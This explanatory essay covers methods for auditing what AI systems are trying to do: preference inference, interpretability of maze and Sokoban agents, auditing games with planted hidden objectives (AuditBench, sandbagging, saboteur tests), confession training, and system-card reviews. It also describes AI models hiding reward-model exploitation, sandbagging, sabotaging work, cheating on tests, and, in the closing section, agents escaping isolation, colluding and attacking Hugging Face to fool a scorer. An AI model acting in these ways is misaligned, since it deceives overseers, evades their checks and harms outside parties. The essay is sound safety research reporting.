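A system with a good aim can still fail or do harm. One that is trying to help a patient may kill her if it has the wrong figure for a safe dose. KataGo was trying to win throughout the ring games, and lost because it misjudged the position. An auditor who has verified a system's aim still needs evidence about its beliefs and the quality of its reasoning.

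A trained network may not have a single aim. It could be a collection of habits, each triggered by different circumstances, with no overall ranking among them. The question "What is it trying to do?" would then have a different answer in each situation, or no useful answer.

### Alice's poker hand

Even if a system has an aim, its behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but their result applies to any policy.

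In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat this only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Two explanations fit:

| What Alice wants | How she judges Bob's hand | Why she calls |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | From the odds, given the visible cards | She thinks she will probably win |
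| To let Bob win, because she hopes to seduce him | From his confident manner | She thinks she will probably lose |

The two preferences are opposites, but either could make calling sensible when paired with a particular way of reasoning. Further observation could show which preference Alice has. If she saw that Bob's cards were weak and still called, most people would conclude that she wanted the money.

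Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a harder case, in which the observer already knows what Alice would do in every possible situation. They divide her policy π into a *reward function* R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which is the procedure, including all its faults, that turns wants into actions. A pair fits if

p(R) = π

Any reward function fits a person's policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. An assistant that could predict the person perfectly might therefore still serve them very badly. Whatever it did, its choice would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

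A planner that ignores what Alice wants is absurd, and one might hope to rule it out by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Start with a reasonable pair, in which Alice wants money and usually plays well. Then reverse both parts, so that she wants to lose money but always chooses as if she wanted the opposite. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

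(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits her behaviour in every situation, and its description is longer by little more than two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are probably even simpler than the reasonable one, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this only informally and present it as a conjecture. A realistic account of a person has to include each of her biases and its strength, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. An account in which she wants to do whatever she does can leave all that out.

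If two pairs lead to the same action in every situation, a company that deploys the policy unchanged will see the same behaviour whichever pair is correct. This limits the problem the theorem poses for an auditor. But the difference matters if someone improves the system. Better reasoning would make Alice richer if she wanted money and poorer if she wanted to lose it. The difference also matters because real auditors have seen only part of a policy's behaviour and predict the rest by guessing its aim.

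Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to assume which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, because observing behaviour can't establish either. The designer of the warehouse robot made such an assumption in estimating that a robot with the right aim would fetch the hidden box nine times in ten. People share enough of these assumptions to understand each other fairly well, but it is much less clear which assumptions suit a trained network.

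They also suggest looking at how Alice decides. If her procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she is after Bob. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her chance of winning. The numbers inside a neural network have no such labels, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they represent.

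### The mouse and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 3.5 million weights and controls a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a random maze and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, and the mouse learned to reach it almost every time. In their tests, Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze.

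In early 2023, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, invited readers of an online forum to forecast the team's results before it published them. He posted the invitation, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, under the name TurnTrout. Readers had to divide 100% between three descriptions of the network: it has a single objective towards which it plans, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it is something weirder.

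The readers disagreed widely. One gave the single objective a probability of 80%, two gave it 10% and another gave it 0.5%. Their probabilities for "something weirder" ranged from 5% to 99%. All of them knew how the network had been trained, and one had discussed the results with the team. They agreed more about how the mouse would act. Several expected it to head for the top right unless the cheese was close, which is roughly what it did.

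The informative mazes have a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. In about 5,000 of these, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path distance from the fork to the cheese. Their formula was right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used to fit it. They take this as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts instead of choosing between them at random.

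The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. For an agent that simply maximised its reward over time, only the number of steps would matter, since it can't walk through walls. The mouse's behaviour looks more like a habit triggered by seeing cheese nearby. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, March 2023), an earlier account of the project, reports that the team predicted this effect but was wrong about another. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was further from the corner, and the team doesn't fully understand why. It had also expected to find at least two goals, the cheese and the corner, and at first dismissed mazes where the mouse did something else as exceptions.

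The researchers then looked inside the network, which halfway through holds 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. By inspection, they found 11 grids whose high values moved with the cheese. To test whether these grids represent the cheese's position, they ran the mouse through one maze while replacing the contents of the 11 grids with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely choice at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was in a different place. So the grids affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, although they seem to carry some other information too.

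When the researchers set a single value in grid 55 to +5.5, the mouse often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Readers of Turner's post had earlier estimated the chance that editing 0.01% of the numbers, or about three, would send the mouse to a range of places in most mazes. Their estimates ran from 1% to 40%. It isn't clear that the result met that standard, because the edit worked well only for places near the route to the top right.

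In medium-sized mazes, the mouse's average probability of stepping along the direct path to the chosen place was about 65% when the team edited one number and about 70% when they edited all 11 grids. At 65% per step, the mouse would walk ten squares without a wrong step only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a wrong step. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the team hadn't found.

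In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with it absent, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity at every later step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it removes the network's information about the cheese, while adding it does nothing because the network already has that information. This would explain why the difference from one maze also worked in other mazes with the cheese in the same place.

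It also casts doubt on the team's description of grid 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why the team didn't treat grid 55 as the network's belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied that any motivation must be built from parts that don't look like motivation, and that whatever draws the mouse to where the cheese normally is should be called a motivation.

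The reader's question matters more for an audit than the reply suggests. If you give a taxi driver the wrong address, she will drive to the wrong house, but you have changed her belief about the destination, not her aim. Similarly, moving the high value in grid 55 changes where the mouse goes to look for cheese. It doesn't show how strongly the network favours cheese over the corner, which an auditor would want to know.

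The maze study therefore supports a claim about actions, which is the forecast of what the mouse does at forks. It also supports a modest claim about aims, which is that the network tends to steer the mouse towards whatever place these grids mark as the cheese's location, and that this tendency competes with a pull towards the top right. The study provides no evidence of plans, because nobody showed that the network represents a route before the mouse takes it.

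### Reading a Sokoban agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike Deep Blue, the agent has no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

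At each of its three layers, the agent's network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers which way the agent would next push a box off the square. The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, the probe has 32 weights wₖ. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding one of the square's 32 numbers g, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. Another probe predicted which way the agent itself would next step onto the square.

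The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board, so the network had already computed something about the agent's future moves. When the researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although a necessary arrow was sometimes missing. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples the agent started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

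Two further results suggest that the agent was still working on its plan while it played. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before playing, the probes became more accurate. The agent also began to benefit from such pauses at about the point in training when the probes could first detect its plans.

To find out whether the plans affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the network's numbers by adding a probe's weights to them:

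g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained probes:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
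|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied a great deal from one probe to another, so a few arbitrary edits must have worked quite often. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be. Even so, the difference is large, especially at the third layer, and is good evidence that the network represents a plan and that the plan guides the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of illustrative examples.

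The study provides much less evidence about the agent's aims, because an agent that aims to put boxes on targets would plan the same routes as one that aims to finish the level. However, the agent usually still solved the level after the edit diverted it from its preferred route. Reaching the same result by a different route is part of what "trying" means, and a fixed sequence of habits would probably not have done this.

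Both teams had advantages that auditors of language models usually lack. Each network stores information about a place in the matching part of a grid, and the researchers could guess which facts to look for. White-box audit tools for language models also read or edit internal activity, but that activity isn't laid out on such a grid. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

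### What an audit of aims adds to a record of actions

The mouse's nearly perfect record in training supported two explanations equally well. It could have been seeking the cheese, or heading for the corner and picking up the cheese there. The researchers moved the cheese and looked inside the network, and found both tendencies. Auditing a system's aims can distinguish between explanations that agree on every case so far, and so give some idea of what the system will do in untried cases.

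Judging what a system is trying to do can also indicate how its behaviour is likely to change as it improves. Two AI medical assistants might make the same dosing errors, one because it has the wrong figures and the other because it is trying to sell more of a drug. Better medical knowledge would make the first safer, but might only help the second sell more.

A record of actions also provides information that an audit of aims can't. The researchers had to count to learn that the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes with a fork, because nobody could have worked that out from the 11 grids. A count includes failures of every kind, whether they come from a bad aim, a false belief, a slipping gripper or a habit that serves no aim, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the network's internal numbers. If a system has caused a serious accident, the claim that it never does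 is false, even if an audit finds that its intentions were good.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky require a procedure that never classifies an unsafe system as safe, and neither the maze study nor the Sokoban study comes close to providing one. The maze study showed that the network tracks the cheese, but also found signs of cheese-tracking mechanisms that it did not locate. To rule out a harmful aim, an auditor would have to explain those mechanisms too, even in a network this small.

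## Tests of auditors on models with planted behaviours

No known auditing procedure is sure to find every harmful aim, but researchers can measure how often a given procedure misses one. They do this with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and a second team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates the model and reports what it finds. The first team then scores the report against the behaviour it planted.

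The score matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks that a model has a hidden behaviour with probability p. The auditor would find the behaviour with probability s if it were there, and never accuses an innocent model. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the model has the behaviour is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If p is one half and s is 90%, this comes to about 9%. If s is 30%, it comes to 41%, so the developer has learned very little. Auditing games are a way of estimating s.

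### The model that exploited its grader

Later games mostly follow one that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses in place of human judges. Reward models are biased, giving some responses high scores for bad reasons. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so. This model aimed to exploit flaws, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which had merely found one in its score.

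*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of an open replication of this model. The replica's makers trained it on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely, to discourage it from disclosing its objective. The replica has 52 known behaviours that serve this one hidden objective.

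An auditor can therefore succeed at two levels, by listing some of the behaviours or by stating the model's aim. Only knowing the aim would also let the auditor predict that the model will exploit a bias that isn't on the list.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams that did not know its objective, and three of the teams identified the objective. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people also cannot repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

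### Anthropic's investigator agents

An *investigator agent* is a language model that has tools and instructions to find out how another model behaves. Researchers can restart the agent from the same state, so they can repeat a game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that played Marks and colleagues' game and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

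The improvement is smaller than one might expect. If four agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. With many agents, at least one should usually have found the right answer. Presumably the agents made similar mistakes, or the pooling often failed to select the right answer.

Anthropic found that two kinds of tool were key to winning. One was semantic search, which looks through the model's training data by meaning instead of exact wording. An auditor who notices a strange piece of advice can search for training documents that would explain it. Outside auditors rarely have the training data, so they usually can't do this.

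The other was interpretability, which includes the sparse autoencoders that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. At each point in a text, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁ to dₙ and describes x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset. Each f measures how active one feature is, and nearly all of them are zero for any given x. In the standard form, training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

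‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

An auditor can read the labels of active features without first deciding which behaviour to look for. But the labels are guesses, and an active feature shows what the model is processing but not how it will act. In one of Anthropic's examples, an auditing agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model.

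Anthropic used Marks and colleagues' game both to develop and to test its investigator, and acknowledges that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

It built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

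### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, so that researchers could compare auditing tools on more than a handful of cases. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes code that just outputs the answers the tests expect.

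The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained a model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for models trained on transcripts. To make auditing harder, they trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method used only examples of responses that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original confessions and cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them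 and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most settings it had one further tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each setting had 896 runs. These are some of the results:

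| Tool added to plain chat | What it can reveal | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | How the model behaves in conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in bulk | What the model writes outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| User simulation, in bulk | What kinds of user the model has learned to expect | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in bulk | How the model continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
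| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Odd behaviour in a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | How answers change when researchers push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means a helper model wrote many varied inputs and gave all the results to the investigator. Without that help, the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than plain chat.

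Nearly all the improvement from text completion came from models trained on documents. The bulk version of text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on such models after the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% after the stronger training. The overall success rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are the same size, so the rate for models trained on transcripts was only about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well write another when asked to continue a text. Behaviours that arise by accident don't usually come with such documents, so the success rate for them would probably be lower than 58.0%.

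The five white-box tools had mixed results. They included sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are models that describe another model's internal activity in words. After the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the rate on transcript-trained models stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did worse than agents with plain chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

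White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One planted behaviour is a bias against AI regulation that appears when a user discusses specific legislation. In one model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using only chat. With sparse autoencoders, the agent found it in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with bulk text completion.

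That model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so its results may overstate how well the tools work. All 12 had received the milder training against confession. This may partly explain why white-box tools worked best on models with that training, although the researchers found large differences between the groups with every type of tool.

### Why useful evidence didn't always help

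Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not necessarily help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Part of the explanation is that agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. The bulk version reliably exposed behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of runs.

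Other tools distracted the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri. As a result, it found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with plain chat. But Petri helped with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Honesty steering did more harm, because it often made models produce false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated.

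Agents also failed to work out what the evidence meant. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. Another model grew peppier as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

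The gap may look larger than it is because the judge that assessed each piece of evidence had been told the planted behaviour, which makes clues seem more obvious. Lehman and colleagues warned of the same hindsight bias in stories about digital evolution. A stronger investigator than Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might also make better use of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that preparing the tools carefully may matter less as agents improve.

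### Training models to report their own objectives

Auditors would need fewer clues if models answered honestly when asked what they were doing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to train GPT-4.1 to do this. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained the model on two examples of each, one in which it answered correctly and one in which it answered wrongly. In both, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the 770 examples mentioned a hidden objective.

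The researchers then put the model through four long tasks. Its instructions gave it a secret objective alongside the user's own and told it never to reveal the secret. In one task it had to book travel for visitors, but only on American Airlines, although those flights were far more expensive. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with

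F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of its admissions that were true and R is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which it admitted to one. F1 is 1 only if the model always confesses when it should and never when it shouldn't. The trained model scored 0.98 on average. The original GPT-4.1 never confessed, so it scored 0. When the researchers followed a fixed script of one multiple-choice question and three open ones, the trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task. It denied having a secret or refused to answer more often when they left out the multiple-choice question and worded the next one more openly.

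The training did not significantly change how often the model carried out its secret objective, so it helps an auditor but doesn't make the model safer by itself. Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model to admit only errors they had placed in the conversation, rather than wrong answers it had produced itself.

The training had a side effect. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt. The model may have confessed partly because it had become less likely to follow the system prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is unlikely to be the main cause.

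A more serious limitation is that the model could read its secret objective in its instructions. A model might pursue an objective that arose in training without being able to describe it.

Shenoy and colleagues trained several hundred versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single small add-on, an *introspection adapter*, that made each version describe its own behaviour. Anyone can attach the adapter to a new version of the same model and ask that version what it has learned. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's real lead may be much smaller.

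The adapter's results on the replica of Marks and colleagues' model show that a model can admit to some of its behaviours without revealing the aim behind them. Over 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to score well with the reward model.

The adapter also produces many false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, which had no planted behaviours, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's own training examples.

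### Ten guesses and no innocent models

AuditBench would not have penalised those false alarms. An agent had ten guesses and succeeded if one of them was right. If it had known the list of 14 behaviours, it could have named any ten and scored 71% without talking to a model. It didn't know the list, but most people would suspect a chatbot of flattery and excessive deference anyway. The comparison between tools is more reliable than the success rates, because every tool got ten guesses. In a real audit, a person would still have to find out which of the ten suspicions was true.

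The scoring can also be too harsh. Llama has odd behaviours of its own, which the researchers did not remove, and an agent got no credit for reporting one.

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this from its instructions. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is a hidden behaviour to find, and may report one that doesn't exist. Two other games tested for such false positives by including models with no planted behaviour.

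*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute organised with partners. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged, meaning they hid a capability during tests, and three that did not. The red team could also give any model harmless but suspicious habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the blue team had wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so it had classified only one of the five correctly. It was then allowed to train the models, and after up to 80 more person-hours it classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would classify 2.5 correctly on average.

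Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The method is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for deciding whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those in a practice game, and one blue team, so they don't claim to have measured a detection rate.

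Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on the two sandbaggers. Of the sandbaggers' responses, 33.0% included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that didn't sandbag. A single such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, and would raise a developer's estimate from 1% to about 2%.

Auditors did much better in a game with less secretive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly, estimating the probability that a model was a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50%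 for each benign model.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations almost every time, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them. The benign versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

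### Planted and natural behaviours

It isn't clear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier. They trained each behaviour in explicitly, and such narrow training tends to change a small part of the model's internal activity that researchers can readily interpret. A broad change such as emergent misalignment could be harder to identify. Their models also show the planted behaviour much more often than the original Llama does, whereas an accidental one might appear once in a hundred thousand conversations.

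On the other hand, when a behaviour arises by accident, usually nobody has trained the model to conceal it. Taylor and colleagues similarly point out that their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than natural ones, because the red team trained them to underperform directly. The models therefore had no need to reason about underperforming in writing, where an auditor might have seen it. The researchers also note that a model that does reason about sandbagging could be harder to catch if it adapts to the auditor's methods.

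One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments tests part of this question. They normally train the adapter on the original model and then add a behaviour to that model. When they planted two AuditBench behaviours in this order, the adapter got the model to describe them in 22% and 26% of responses. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the original model. A developer looking for something that arose early in training is closer to the second situation. But researchers had still planted these behaviours, and the adapter sometimes detected them even though it had not been trained to report those particular behaviours.

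Anthropic argues that planted behaviours provide the known answer needed to measure how much an auditor finds, but accepts that they may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore test auditors on models trained in several different ways, because nobody knows which of them will most resemble future models. Success depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all their tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If natural behaviours are as hard to find as those in the hardest group, a developer who thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a hidden behaviour should still put the chance at about 44% after an auditor finds nothing.

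## What audits of commercial models have found and missed

Nobody plants a behaviour in a commercial model for auditors to find, so they have no list of known behaviours to check their findings against. They usually learn what they missed only when the model later does something their report didn't mention, which happened several times in 2026.

### What a pre-release assessment contains

Companies that sell large language models usually publish a *system card* for each one that reports what they tested before release. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The card's alignment assessment covered reward hacking (another name for specification gaming), the model's ability to sabotage work, and *evaluation awareness* (recognising that a situation is a test).

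Assessors put the model through simulated scenarios and examine what it does. They can add white-box measurements like those AuditBench compared. Outside groups may also get early access to the model. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment. The model's developer then combines the evidence into an overall judgement of risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the model's alignment risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison is reasonable and saves work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to Opus 5.

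"Very low risk" is closest to a claim about results, namely that the model's own misbehaviour is unlikely to cause serious harm. It is not a forecast of any action or a measured rate, though the evidence for it combines rates with judgements about the model's aims.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum review of an earlier card, raises three concerns about how Anthropic reaches such verdicts. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down, Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The reviewer concludes that Anthropic states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

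Assessments can also be too short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Claude Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on a network, and reviewers cannot observe the whole of a week-long task in 24 hours.

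Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on 7 April 2026. Three days later it clarified that some of its statements about risk covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards.

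The tests measured whether an agent could break into a particular piece of software. A high score would have been evidence of capability, but the tests did not measure what else an agent might do to get that score. An assessment tied to public release comes too late for a model a company is already running internally.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Anticipating trouble therefore required someone to notice what agents were already doing and conclude that they might do it again on a larger scale, rather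 than to imagine a new kind of behaviour.

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible. But about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack.

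Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Some agents assigned tasks and recruited others, so the 533 decisions were far from independent. The usual statistics for repeated trials therefore don't apply, and the figure can't be read as the rate at which an agent working alone would attack a company. METR also judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. Testing agents one at a time would have had little chance of revealing this.

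OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is some reassurance about customers' use of its models, but it is OpenAI's own finding, because METR had agreed not to assess how effective the safeguards were.

### How METR inferred the agents' motives

METR had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the tasks.

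A wish to steal answers or a wish to fool the scorer could explain why the agents broke into a site that might hold records of the test, so METR needed evidence that fitted one motive better than the other. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks, so stealing answers would have gained them little. But their written reasoning and actions both assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent days on projects to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after it had produced nothing useful about the scorer, but this evidence is weaker because many agents' runs also ended at that point.

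The chains of thought also contained reasons for joining the attack. Agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

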